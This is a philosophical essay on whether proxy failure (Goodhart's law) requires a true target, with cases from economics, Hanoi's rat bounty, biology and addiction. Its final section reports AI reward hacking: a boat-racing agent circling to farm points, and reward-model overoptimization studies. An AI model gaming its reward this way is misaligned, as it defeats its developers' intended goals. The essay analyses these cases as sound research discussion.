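# Does a Failing Metric Need a True Target? Proxy Failure and Objective and Subjective Value

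## What is claimed when a metric is said to fail

Proxy failure happens when people measure one quantity in place of what they want, act on the measurement, and find that it no longer tracks what they want. The mismatch often grows as they try harder to improve the measurement. Many writers call this Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Governments track gross domestic product because they cannot measure welfare directly, universities count citations because nobody has a measure of good research, and people who want to be healthy count their steps. The quantity they measure is the proxy, or metric, and the target is the standard by which somebody judges the proxy.

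People who say a metric has failed sound as if they are stating a fact, and they seem to assume a definite target that the metric should have tracked. Whether such a target always exists, and whether it must be the only correct one, is as much a philosophical question as a statistical one. It leads to an old dispute about whether anything has value independently of what people want.

Suppose a school district wants its pupils to learn mathematics and gives them a forty-question test each spring. In the first year nobody prepares for the test, and the pupils who score well are mostly the ones who can do mathematics. Then the district ties teachers' pay to the average score. The teachers study past tests, notice that no question takes more than two steps, and spend the winter on the kinds of question that come up. Scores rise, but the pupils solve unfamiliar problems no better than before,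 and perhaps worse. Most people would say that the test has failed as a measure of what the pupils know.

### From a remark about money to a saying about measures

Goodhart was talking about central banks, which in the early 1970s wanted to control inflation and took the quantity of money as an intermediate variable they might be able to manage. Economists measure money in several ways, and each country tended to pick the measure that had so far shown the most stable relationship with national income, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. In his own account, *Goodhart’s law* (2018), Goodhart allows that the oil shock and the property boom and bust of 1973–74 would explain some of this, but he was struck that the breakdown seemed worst for the quantities the banks had chosen to steer by. So he told a conference in Sydney in 1975 that "any observed statistical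 regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it", where the pressure is "for control purposes". He meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line", based on some limited observation and no deeper theory.

This first version is modest. It concerns a regularity between two quantities that statisticians can measure, money and income. An economist can check whether the regularity has collapsed without having an opinion on whether low inflation is good.

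The wording that most people now quote came two decades later, from an anthropologist writing about the spread of auditing through British universities. Strathern (1997), in *'Improving ratings'*, put it like this: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was drawing on Hoskin (1996), in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, who had written that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". (In both sentences "target" means the number people aim at, which is the proxy in the vocabulary used here. From here on, "target" always means the standard behind the number.)

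Strathern's wording adds the word "good", which raises the question of what the measure is a good measure of. Goodhart's version did not raise this question, but it matters for Strathern's own subject, the audit of higher education. She observed that such an audit looks less at the students' education than at the institution's provision for it. An auditor might find the provision excellent in a university whose students learn very little. Whether that audit has failed depends on whether it was meant to assess provision or learning.

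### The proxy U and the target V

The usual formal model assumes that there is a true target. Let s be a possible outcome. The target is a function V that gives every outcome a number, higher for better, and the proxy is another function U. In the school example, s describes everything the pupils know and can do at the end of the year, U(s) is their average score, and V(s) is how well they have learned mathematics. Someone who cannot observe V chooses by U instead, for instance by accepting only outcomes with U(s) at or above some cut-off. Raising the cut-off is one way to apply pressure.

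Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can go wrong. In the regressional kind, selecting for a high U also selects for the noise that separates U from V, so V is lower than the score suggests. In the extremal kind, selection reaches a range where the old relationship between U and V no longer holds, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was built to measure. In the causal kind, the person in charge changes U in a way that does not raise V, like a teacher who alters the grades. In the adversarial kind, other people with their own goals cause the failure once they have a reason to care about U, as the residents of colonial Hanoi did when the government paid a bounty for rats' tails. Several of these often occur together. The teachers in the school district were adversaries in this sense, though they may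 have been conscientious.

The regressional kind is simple enough to compute. Let V and the noise X be independent, each with a normal distribution of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let U = V + X. A pupil scores 3. Since V and X have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way, neither has a claim to more than half of the 3, and the best prediction of V is 1.5. The general rule is

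E[V | U = u] = u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)),

which here comes to u/2. Halve the standard deviation of the noise and a score of 3 predicts 2.4; double it and the same score predicts only 0.6.

A score of 4 predicts a V of 2, so the gap between score and prediction has grown from 1.5 to 2. But the predicted V has risen too, and the pupil with the 4 is still the better choice. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as the most fundamental of those they describe, and as unavoidable with an inexact metric. That seems right, but "failure" is a strong word when choosing by U is still sensible.

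The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, uses the term for something worse, where continuing to maximise the proxy eventually lowers the target. In one of his examples, only happiness x and beauty y matter, with V = x + y. Neither can fall below zero, and limited resources restrict the possible combinations to those with 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. V is highest, at about 6.64, when x and y are both about 3.32. If people can measure happiness but not beauty, and so maximise U = x, then y falls to zero and x rises to about 4.25, which makes V about 4.25 too. For a society that started with 3 of each, V falls from 6 to 4.25. A society that started with 2 of each gains a little, from 4 to 4.25, but misses most of the gain it could have made.

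Each of these statements presupposes V. The noise X is U minus V, so without V there is no noise either. The extremal case needs a relationship between U and V that can change. The teacher who alters the grades does something wrong in the model only because learning, which is V in this case, does not change. And without V, we cannot say that beauty was part of what mattered.

These models include V by stipulation, which is a good way to build a model. Manheim and Garrabrant define the "true goal" as a mapping from states of the world to real numbers, which the person in charge knows only incompletely. *On the strength of goodhart's law*, a workshop paper by Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi on this line of formal work, also describes the intended goal as unknown. Calling a goal unknown still assumes that it exists and could be discovered. Because the models assume V, they can't show whether a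 particular person or school district has one.

### The puzzle

Put as an argument, the difficulty looks like this:

1. To fail is to diverge from something.
2. That something must be a function that ranks outcomes.
3. People's values may form no such function.
4. So talk of a metric's failure may be empty.

"Empty" means that the complaint would be about nothing, just as nobody could complain that a map was inaccurate if there were no place that it mapped.

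The first premise is hard to resist. When a clock is wrong, for example, it is wrong about the time. The premise also applies to Goodhart's bankers, even though all that happened to them was that one measured quantity stopped moving with another. A statistician with no stake in the matter would have called that a change, but it was a failure for the bankers because they had picked the quantity of money as a way to control inflation.

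The second premise assumes a lot. If V assigns a number to every outcome, then for any two outcomes, either one is better or they are exactly equal in value, and the ranking has no cycles. Neth partly answers whether a claim of failure needs all of this by working out how much each of several conditions for proxy failure presupposes about V.

He starts from a model that the computer scientists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell published in 2020. The proxy in this model leaves out some features of the world, and every feature uses resources. Any resources an omitted feature uses could go to a measured one instead, so if maximising the proxy settles on a final outcome, every omitted feature is at its lowest possible level there. This conclusion follows from the model's assumptions about resources without using V, which is needed only to say that the outcome is bad.

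Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a condition under which maximising a proxy eventually leaves things worse than they began. It requires V to be definite except for the choice of zero point and unit, like temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Neth objects to the condition for a different reason. It excludes any V with a worst possible level, though proxies can plainly fail where there is a limit to how bad things get. He proposes two conditions that require less. The stronger, Actual Balance, requires that some feature the proxy omits is above its minimum today, and that every feasible outcome with that feature at its minimum is worse than today. Suppose the school's pupils can now reason through some unfamiliar problems, and that a school where they could not reason at all would be worse than this one, whatever its scores. If the rest of the model also fits, maximising a score that ignores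 reasoning will in the long run leave the school worse off than it began. Actual Balance uses only a ranking of outcomes, without numbers, and Neth adds that the ranking need not be complete. His weaker condition, Minimal Balance, needs no ranking, only a set of best outcomes, in each of which some omitted feature is above its minimum.

So "function" in the second premise is too strong. A weaker version of the argument still works with "ranking, possibly with gaps" or even "set of best outcomes" in its place, because something still has to make one outcome better than another. Neth says his problem arises even if there is a correct way to trade one feature against another, and he leaves aside whether there is.

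This brings in the third premise. A parent may be unable to say whether an extra hour of music would be better for her daughter than an extra hour of fractions. Adding ten more minutes of music doesn't settle the matter, as it should if she valued the two equally. No function into the real numbers can represent values like hers. People also want different things in September and in June, and say one thing while doing another, so it is unclear what such a function would be a function of. Some researchers who study how machines might learn human values have concluded that humans have no V.

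But the conclusion is hard to believe. Parents who could never agree on a full ranking of educations, or even produce one individually, still agree that something went wrong with the spring test. Either their complaint is nonsense, or one of the premises sets a stronger condition than the complaint needs.

### Four meanings of "a true target exists"

The phrase "true target" combines four claims: that there is some standard by which to judge the proxy (existence), that exactly one such standard is correct (uniqueness), that it settles every comparison between outcomes (determinacy), and that it would be the standard whatever anybody wanted or approved of (independence). A person can accept any of the first three and reject the next.

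There can be a definite standard for judging a metric without there being only one. An engineering faculty wants school-leavers who can follow a proof, and a bank wants clerks who can add a column of figures accurately. The district's mathematics test may do well by the bank's standard and badly by the faculty's, and nothing about the case so far makes either standard the correct one.

A standard can be the only correct one and still leave some comparisons open, so uniqueness does not require determinacy. Suppose a benefactor leaves money for a school prize, and the deed is the only authority on who deserves it. The deed ranks one pupil above another if she is better at both mathematics and Latin. Ada is better than Ben at both, so she ranks above him. Clara is better than Ada at Latin but worse at mathematics, and the deed does not settle which of them should have the prize. The deed is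 the one correct standard, but it gives only a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of pupils and not others.

A ranking can be determinate without being independent of anyone's preferences. Suppose Ana can rank all twenty flavours in an ice cream shop, with no gaps and no circles. Her ranking is the correct one for deciding what she should order for herself, but only because of what she likes, and it changes if her tastes change. A friend who guesses her favourite from what she bought last summer is using a proxy. If he guesses wrong, he is wrong by a standard that consists only in what Ana likes.

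Values can be independent of what people think and still be indeterminate. For example, cruelty might be bad whatever anyone thinks of it, while no fact settles whether a life spent on music is better than one spent on mathematics.

Of the four claims, the formal picture assumes determinacy, since V gives every outcome a number. It also assumes that there is just one such V for any one person in charge, apart from the choice of scale, but it does not assume independence. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect by reference to a goal "which the optimizer intends", so "true" in their "true goal" is closer to "actual" than to "objective". The psychologist Donald Campbell, who reached a law much like Goodhart's at about the same time and, as Manheim and Garrabrant note, arguably before him, also judges failure against what someone intended. He warned that heavy use of a social indicator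 for making decisions will corrupt the process that somebody intended it to monitor. His *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) begins from the observation that projects to improve society do not always have "their intended effects". Since intentions belong to people, a planner could fail to achieve what she intended even if there were no objective value.

### Objective and subjective value

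Value is objective if it does not depend on what anyone wants, approves or would approve. It is subjective if it depends on the attitudes of some person or group. These may be their current attitudes or their idealised attitudes, which they would have under better conditions such as full information and clear reasoning. A target that is independent in the sense above is a target of objective value.

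When the value is moral, philosophers also disagree about what moral statements do and what could make them true. An example of such a statement is that it is wrong to drill children for a test and leave them ignorant.

Moral realists hold that the statement describes a fact, that some statements of this sort are true, and, in the version relevant here, that their truth does not depend on anyone's attitudes. Constructivists also think there are moral truths, but hold that these come from a procedure or standpoint, such as what people would agree to under fair conditions or what anyone who values things at all is committed to. Expressivists hold that a person who makes the statement is primarily expressing an attitude, such as disapproval or a plan for how to act, rather than describing a fact. Many of them argue that people can still call such statements true, meaning roughly that they share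 the attitude. Error theorists agree with realists that the statement is meant to describe an objective moral fact, but they think there are no such facts, so no statement that something is right or wrong is true.

None of these positions settles the third premise of the puzzle. A realist can believe in objective moral facts and still find that the parents' own values are too tangled for any function to describe, or that the moral facts themselves have gaps. An error theorist on the school board can still complain that the test no longer measures mathematics, since mathematics is what the district set out to teach. But she could not consistently add that the district would have been morally wrong to want something else.

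## Rat tails in Hanoi and peacock tails: whose goal is missed

Sometimes the target is clear because an official has announced it. In 1902 the French colonial government of Hanoi wanted fewer rats in the city and paid people to kill them. Economists now cite the results as a warning. Biologists and neuroscientists have since described the peacock's tail and drug addiction in the same terms, although nobody announced a target for the peacock's tail.

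### The bounty on rats

The historian Michael Vann found the story by accident in the spring of 1995, while working in the French colonial archives in Aix-en-Provence. To keep himself entertained, he sent for a file called "Destruction of Animals in the City". As he told Franceschini in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*, it held about a hundred identical forms giving the number of rats killed in two districts of Hanoi between April and July 1902. The daily count started at a few hundred but soon reached the thousands, often between 7,000 and 14,000, and peaked at more than 20,000. It then fell, reaching zero on the last form, and nothing in the file explained why.

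Vann pieced the rest together from other archives. In the 1890s the French had built modern sewers, which mainly served their own part of the city. Brown rats arrived from China on ships and trains and thrived in the sewers, and residents reported rats climbing up the pipes and out of the toilets. There was plague in southern China, and researchers had recently discovered that rat fleas spread it, so the health officials panicked. The Vietnamese sewer workers refused to hunt the rats and went on strike. In April the city began to pay for dead rats.

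As the dead rats piled up, officials realised that they did not want thousands of them at city hall, so they asked people to bring only the tails, for about a penny each, as Vann explained to Gilbert (2018) in *Interview with Michael G. Vann*. The city opened the scheme to the general public at the same time, according to John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*.

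After about three months, the officials found live rats without tails. A rat can breed without its tail, so anyone who cut it off and released the rat could expect more tails later. In villages outside Hanoi, people had set up rat farms, and smugglers were bringing in rats from all over northern Vietnam. In John and colleagues' version, the city ended the programme, people released their worthless rats, and the rat population surged. Vann's short accounts of the hunt leave out this episode, so it is less certain than the rest. According to Vann, the authorities found it more effective to quarantine the sick, burn their belongings and seize corpses, all of which the people of Hanoi hated.

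The count was a poor guide to the rat population even before anybody cheated. People brought in more and more corpses while the number of rats underground seemed not to change, which could happen if rats bred as fast as people killed them. Once people started farming rats, the count became misleading, since a tail might come from a rat that somebody had bred for its tail.

We can easily call the bounty a failure because the officials had said what they wanted, and we don't have to share their aim to judge the bounty by it. Someone who thinks the French should not have been in Hanoi can agree that it failed, and be glad. Vann, in Saigoneer's *How Hanoi's Infectious Rats and Impish Locals Bamboozled the French in 1902*, calls the episode "a story of the supposedly powerless outsmarting the powerful". The rat farmers had no complaint about tails as a measure, since each tail earned them a penny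 however they got it.

Even here, the bounty can be judged against more than one aim. The officials wanted fewer rats because they were afraid of plague. If the bounty had cleared the sewers of rats but plague had come anyway, it would have achieved the first aim without protecting the city. It probably did badly on both counts, since smugglers were bringing rats into Hanoi from elsewhere.

### Regulator, goal, agent and proxy

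John and colleagues, who come from neuroscience, biology and economics, think that Hanoi is one instance of something that also happens in schools, companies, animals and brains. They describe all of these with four terms. A regulator is "any entity with an apparent goal", which it pursues by rewarding or selecting others. The goal, which plays the part of the target, is the state the regulator seeks to bring about. The agents are whatever the regulator rewards or selects, and they need not be human or conscious. The proxy is some output or property of the agents that the regulator uses to approximate the goal. Their three main examples from outside the office and the school come out like this:

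| | Hanoi | Peafowl | Addiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | the colonial government | peahens choosing mates | the brain system that sets priorities among actions |
| Goal | fewer rats | fitter offspring | the person's fitness, utility or wellbeing |
| Agents | people who bring in tails | peacocks | neural representations of actions and things |
| Proxy | rat tails | plumage | dopamine signals |

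John and colleagues count even a partial divergence between proxy and goal as failure, much as economists speak of market failure without meaning that a market has collapsed. They argue that there is pressure towards failure when agents gain or lose by the proxy and some ways of raising it serve the goal less well than others. In Hanoi, people could get a tail by killing a sewer rat, or by cutting off its tail and releasing it, which left the number of rats unchanged. A grating over a sewer pipe would have kept rats out but earned no bounty, because it produced no tails. John and colleagues add that actions which raise only the proxy often seem to take less effort.

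The risk of failure can counter this pressure. A company that rewards its staff by a measure that has drifted far from what makes money may go bankrupt, so its managers have a reason to correct the measure. Similarly, a peacock whose tail is too large will not survive to display it.

They also explain why regulators tend to end up with a single number. Anyone who wants to pick the better of any two options without ever contradicting an earlier choice has to be able to rank the options, and a number is the obvious way to record a ranking. They concede that not all goals can be described this way. A regulator can therefore have a proxy that ranks every option even when its goal does not, so the neatness of the number is not evidence about the goal.

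In an organisation, one person's proxy is often another person's goal. Suppose a company wants profit and judges its sales department by revenue, and the department judges its salespeople by the number of calls they make. A salesman who hangs up on a promising customer to fit in another call has raised his number and lost a sale. The department has reason to say that the number of calls has failed as a measure, but the salesman doesn't, because he was told to make calls and has made a great many. John and colleagues insist that a claim of failure concerns the regulator's goal and not the agent's.

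### Goals that nobody states

Unlike a department manager, a peahen can't be asked what she wants. She may act as if she were trying to have the fittest possible offspring, but presumably she has no such thought. John and colleagues therefore describe her goal in terms of teleonomy, the practice of treating a system as if it had a goal because doing so explains its behavior usefully and economically. They take the idea from the biologist Ernst Mayr and compare it to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. In an appendix, they add that words such as "goal" and "hack" are often metaphors, and that their use of them does not depend on whether such goals are real.

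A biologist can explain some animal colours by ascribing to females the goal of finding a healthy mate. In many bird species, females prefer red males, whose colour comes from pigments called carotenoids. If only healthy males can spare much pigment, red is a sign of health and the preference makes sense. Males could also exploit it. Some male birds have feathers whose structure makes them look more colourful without extra pigment, and some male fish make a different pigment that may take fewer resources to make. On this account, the imitation works because females use colour to judge health.

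The biologist Ronald Fisher offered a rival explanation for the peacock's tail. A peahen who preferred short tails would have short-tailed sons, and other peahens would reject them. Fisher argued that this alone can keep a preference for long tails going, whether or not long tails have anything to do with health. In one of the twenty commentaries that *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published with the article, Nonacs argues that the peahen's true goal already depends on the tail, since attractive sons bring her descendants. By this standard, the long tail is a good proxy for her goal.

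John and colleagues call this a valid view and answer with a thought experiment. On a neighbouring island, predators catch any peacock with an unusually long tail, so long tails never spread. The birds there waste less energy on display and are fitter on average. The long tail is a failure if we judge by how the population fares, but a success if we judge by how many descendants one peahen leaves. They then concede that anyone can choose a goal for a system under which there is no proxy failure, and recommend "rejecting the notion of a correct goal".

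As far as they know, they are the first to describe addiction as proxy failure. The brain has to decide which actions deserve time, attention and energy, but it cannot directly measure how good each would be for the person, so it uses dopamine as an estimate. When something turns out better than expected, a burst of dopamine strengthens the connections behind the action that led to it, making the person more likely to repeat it. Drug use raises the estimate without the benefits that normally go with it. The person comes to overvalue the drug, needs larger doses as the response weakens, and loses interest in other things. The agents in this case are patterns of neural activity, so the failure doesn't involve deliberate cheating.

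John and colleagues say that the brain promotes the organism's "fitness, utility, or wellbeing" and that their account works for each. This leaves open which goal the dopamine signal has failed to track. The choice may not matter for someone whom heroin has made ill and solitary. But Ainslie, another commentator, points out that birth control increases people's welfare and reduces the number of their offspring. A brain that leads someone to use it promotes their wellbeing but reduces their fitness. The account therefore gives us three claims of failure, one for each goal, and some may be true when others are false.

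The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy went further in 1988 and argued that an addict who takes drugs is acting on his preferences like anyone else. If whatever people do shows what they prefer, then the dopamine signal cannot lead them away from what they prefer. John and colleagues object that this rules out the failure by assumption. Their own account requires only that we not automatically equate what a person does with what would be good by that person's own standards.

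That request is awkward for someone who ascribes goals in order to explain behaviour. The goal that best fits an addict's behaviour is to get the drug, and the goal that best fits the peahen's is a mate with a long tail. To find any failure, the observer has to ascribe a goal that fits less closely and treat whatever behaviour doesn't fit it as error. This can be reasonable. "She is looking for a healthy mate and goes by colour" explains more than "she likes red", because it also explains where the liking came from. But the observer has to judge which explanation is better, and sometimes two may be equally good.

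### Whose desires count

Pernu, another commentator, asks whose desires count if failure is a mismatch between what happened and what was desired. We see addiction as a failure because we take the point of view of the whole person and her long-term plans. For the dopamine system, as John and colleagues quote him, "there's a success". If the addict is willing, it may be a success for her too.

Pernu proposes that we stop talking about goals and describe all these cases as engineers would, as controllers that adjust to one another through signals. Pernu would decide which of two controllers has failed by looking at the larger system that contains both. John and colleagues doubt that this gets rid of goals, since an engineer's controller also has a state it is meant to reach. They also doubt that the larger system is always the one that matters. Suppose a food company raises its profits by making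 its customers addicted to its products. The market contains the customers, but John and colleagues think that profit should arguably give way to what the customers want.

They are surely right about the customers. But in saying so they do more than ascribe goals to explain behaviour. A market may behave as if it pursued growth, and a customer as if she pursued her own wellbeing. Both descriptions may be useful, but neither settles which of the two we should care about. The paper comes close to making this point when it says that disputes about the correct goal are mostly about interpretation in biology, but tend to become disputes about which goals to pursue when they concern people.

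Fernández-Dols, a social psychologist, thinks the fault often lies in the goal. The idea of proxy failure suits goals that people can test physically or that rules define, like checkmate in chess. It suits justice, liberty or sanctity much less, because no single standard can express such an idea, and people are wrong to treat the one they adopt as definitive. Institutions can survive for centuries on the illusion that they are achieving such goals. On this view, even in Hanoi the fault lay in the goal rather than in the rat count, because the French wanted to build a new France in the tropics, complete with sewers in which rats would thrive, and that was impossible.

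This objection is not persuasive as an account of Hanoi. Transplanting France may have been impossible, but reducing the number of rats between April and July was not, and the penny paid for each tail is enough to explain why people bred rats. The objection is stronger for sanctity and justice, but it conflates two difficulties, that a goal is unattainable and that it is indefinite. Nobody can draw a perfect circle, but it is usually clear which of two drawings comes closer. If justice is like this, a proxy for it can fail in the ordinary way. If instead there is no fact about which of two societies is more just, even when they differ greatly, the proxy has nothing to track. John and colleagues address only the first difficulty. They agree that abstract goals remain unattainable, but say that a proxy can still approximate a goal that we deem worthy.

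Bartlett is more sympathetic to teleonomy than Pernu is, but he wants an objective method for identifying goals, because otherwise an investigator could assign whatever purpose suits the argument. He suggests counting a process as goal-directed if reaching the goal takes energy and helps the system maintain itself. This would include many processes in a living body but exclude the peacock's tail, which uses a lot of energy without helping to maintain any system. In their reply, John and colleagues mostly defend their treatment of natural selection, which Bartlett finds too generous.

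### Whether biological function can settle it

Philosophers of biology have looked for a similar objective standard. The heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function, so a heart malfunctions if it pumps badly but not if it pumps silently. This standard seems to come from the organism. If so, some signals could fail even if nobody had ever wanted anything.

Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that a thing's function is the effect that explains why it is there. Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, not because they thump. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed this idea using natural selection. In their view, the heart's function is, roughly, what hearts did in the past that helped animals with hearts leave descendants. Philosophers call this a selected-effect account. It allows for malfunction, because a diseased heart has the same ancestry as a healthy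 one and therefore the same function, even if it has never performed it, and that function doesn't depend on an observer.

Robert Cummins argued in 1975 that scientists ascribe functions to explain how a complicated system does something. They pick a capacity, such as the body's capacity to supply its tissues with oxygen, and work out what each part contributes. That contribution is the part's function, whatever its history. This fits the way physiologists work. William Harvey discovered in the seventeenth century that the heart pumps blood, and he knew nothing of natural selection. But on Cummins's account, a part's function depends on which capacity someone wants to explain. The heart's function is to make a thumping sound if we want to explain how patients give doctors information through a stethoscope.

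Malfunction is the hard case for Cummins's account, on which a part has the function of pumping because it can pump. A heart that cannot pump lacks that function, so it is hard to say that it fails to perform it. Comparing the diseased heart with most hearts does not solve the problem, because if an epidemic damaged nearly every heart, the damaged ones would be typical but still damaged. The patient's need for a working heart in order to live is a good standard, but it depends on her wanting to live, so it requires an observer.

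On a selected-effect account, the function of the peahen's preference depends on whether earlier females who shared it left more descendants because their chicks were healthier or because their sons were more attractive. Choosing a sickly male with a splendid tail would defeat that function in the first case but fulfil it in the second. Biologists still disagree about how reliably such signals indicate quality. Both effects may have contributed, in which case the preference may have no single function.

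Evolutionary history does not always determine a single function for a trait. A frog snaps at small dark things that move, which in its pond are nearly always flies, but it will also snap at a lead pellet flicked past it. When it does, its eyesight has failed if the function was to detect food, but has worked perfectly if the function was to detect small dark moving things. Both descriptions fit what happened to the frog's ancestors, who ate because they snapped at such things. Some philosophers think one description is better, but they disagree about which.

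The account gives some reason to disagree with Pernu about addiction. The dopamine system presumably spread because it guided animals towards food, mates and other things that helped them leave descendants. In an addict, it may guide behaviour away from food. Its chemistry may be normal, so perhaps it is not malfunctioning, just as a good compass next to a magnet is not broken. But it is not doing what it was selected for, so it is hard to call this a success, even for the dopamine system.

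Competing organisms may each have functions of their own. Opossums sometimes give birth to more young than the mother can feed, and John and colleagues cite an observer who in 1920 watched eighteen newborns race for thirteen teats. They suggest that the race works as a test in which the mother uses speed as a proxy for quality. Newborn marsupials have exceptionally strong forearms, so a less healthy one that has put its growth into its arms can beat a healthier rival. When that happens, the race has failed if it was selected for picking out healthy young, but the forearms have succeeded if they were selected for reaching a teat. Both can be true because they concern different functions, and neither depends on anybody's attitudes.

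A selected function may be objective in this sense and still give nobody a reason to care about it. Taste receptors for sweetness help animals find energy-rich food. The sweetener aspartame activates them about two hundred times as strongly as sugar does but supplies very few calories. When someone has a diet drink, the receptors fail at what they evolved to do. But she chose the drink because it tastes sweet and has few calories, so John and colleagues count this as a case in which her goal makes use of the failure. It would be strange to tell her that something had gone wrong. The evolved function provides a standard that is independent of what she wants, but it isn't a standard of what is good for her.

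The officials in Hanoi had said that they wanted to be rid of the rats, and this aim mattered to them. We can call the result a failure because they had stated the aim. A biologist who watched the city government for three months without understanding French might reasonably have concluded that it was collecting tails, since it paid for them and people brought them in by the thousand. But their stated aim did not settle every case. The sewers served the French Quarter, while about nine-tenths of the population lived in the old town, which mostly had gutters. If the bounty had merely driven the rats from the French Quarter to the old town, a French householder might have called it a success, and the aim of fewer rats in Hanoi would not have told him whether he was entitled to leave out the people who now had them.

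## A boat race and a reward model: failure against a target fixed by the experimenter

In a computer experiment, researchers can decide what counts as success before they start, which ought to make failure easy to recognise. A well-known example of failure comes from 2016, when OpenAI was training programs to play racing games by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and becomes more likely to repeat the ones that earn a reward. In one of the games, CoastRunners, most players take the aim to be finishing a boat race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points only for hitting targets along the route. Clark and Amodei explain in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) that the researchers had assumed the score would reflect how well a program raced.

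Their program steered the boat into an isolated lagoon, where it turned in a large circle and knocked over three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It never finished the race, but on average it scored 20 per cent more than human players.

This is one of the clearest cases of proxy failure. OpenAI had put the game into a benchmark, a standard set of tests, to compare how well programs race, and a boat circling in a lagoon isn't racing. We need to know very little about the target to see this. DeepMind (2020), another AI company, describes the intended goal as finishing as quickly as possible and doesn't mention the other boats. We might judge a fast boat that comes second differently under the two descriptions, but under either one, any boat that finishes has done better than one that never does.

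Whether the boat failed does depend on somebody's purpose. It failed by OpenAI's, because OpenAI had not chosen the game to find out who could collect the most points. A player who cared only about points would admire the boat's circling in the lagoon, and might say that everyone else had misunderstood the game.

### A reward model in place of human judges

Anyone can see whether a boat has crossed a finishing line, but judging whether a chatbot has given a good answer takes longer. Developers therefore ask people to compare pairs of answers and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people will choose. They then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score highly. The score is a proxy for human judgement. To find out when it stops matching human judgement, a researcher would have to keep paying people to judge more answers.

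Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a cheaper method in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They treated the scores of one reward model, which had 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), as the truth, and called it the gold model. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers by marking the answer with the higher gold score as better. On most of these comparisons, they trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to serve as proxies. They then raised the proxy score in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, they train the language model itself to write answers with higher proxy scores. With both methods, the gold score first rose and later fell while the proxy score kept rising.

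To describe the curve, they needed a measure of how hard they had pushed. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the language model answers just as it did at the start, and grows as its answers become less like the original ones. If d is the square root of this divergence, and the average gold score starts at zero, then the gold score R is close to

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

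R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants that the researchers fit to the data. Suppose that α is 1 and β is 0.2 in the first formula (I chose these numbers only to keep the arithmetic easy).

The gold score rises to 1.25 at d = 2.5, which means choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. It would fall back to zero at d = 5, but that would require choosing the best of nearly 200 billion.

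Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using values of n up to 1,000, then tested it on values up to 60,000. Larger proxies failed less, with β falling smoothly as their size increased. Proxies of any size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

Simple noise can't explain the fall, because with simple noise a higher score always predicts a higher V, as in the earlier example where a score of 3 predicted a V of 1.5. Gao and colleagues mostly attribute the fall to answers unlike any the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were better in the training data, the proxy may keep giving longer answers higher scores after extra length has stopped helping.

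The gold model was itself a proxy, which OpenAI had trained to predict human labellers' choices. If a developer optimized hard enough for its score, human approval would presumably rise and then fall in the same way. Within the experiment, though, its score defined quality, so an answer it scored low counted as bad even if every human reader would have liked it. Gao and colleagues call this their main limitation, since they leave out any gap between the labels and what people actually want. OpenAI researchers likewise assume "access to the true objective" in a post on the mathematics of best-of-n sampling, and set aside whether human preferences measure what we care about.

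This is a sensible way to run an experiment. The 6-billion-parameter model is the target because the smaller models learned from its choices. If the researchers had trained the larger model on a smaller model's choices, the smaller model would have been the target.

Other researchers have since repeated the experiment with different judges. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) studied training methods that use no separate reward model, with GPT-4 judging which answers were better. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted their results. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the pattern is consistent across training methods and model sizes. Retraining the reward model on fresh human judgements slows the decline, but each round helps less than the last.

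Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and asked how much the number of comparisons, M, matters. In a simplified model, they proved that the greatest possible improvement grows roughly as the square root of the permitted divergence or of log M, whichever is smaller. Curves of this shape fitted their experiments closely. Because log M grows so slowly, extra comparisons soon add very little. When M is the limiting factor, doubling the improvement that 1,000 comparisons allow would take roughly a trillion comparisons.

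Researchers often defend gold models by analogy, as in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). A small model imitating a large one is supposed to be like a large model imitating the very large "human RM", a reward model that people carry in their heads. The analogy assumes that people's judgements come from a single scoring function, which is one of the points in dispute.

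### Errors with thick tails

Whether optimizing a proxy does harm also depends on how its errors are distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the proxy as the target plus a discrepancy and vary the discrepancy's distribution. If the target and the discrepancy are both normally distributed, the correlation between proxy and target among the top candidates fades extremely slowly. If the discrepancy has a thick tail, enormous errors are more common. The candidates at the very top of the ranking are then mostly those with enormous errors, and their V may be no better than average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when further selection is useless for the target, and strong when it is harmful.

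As a rule of thumb for one thick-tailed case, selecting fewer than about half the candidates can be counterproductive if the proxy and target have a correlation of 0.9. Safely selecting the top 1 per cent in this case requires a correlation of about 0.99995.

They also simulate an algorithm that recommends things to a user who gets hooked on whatever it shows him. The measure used to choose between versions of the algorithm underestimates how easily he gets hooked. Across many versions, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal. Yet the version that ranked first on the measure scored only 986 on the goal, while the best of the 100,000 versions scored more than 56,000.

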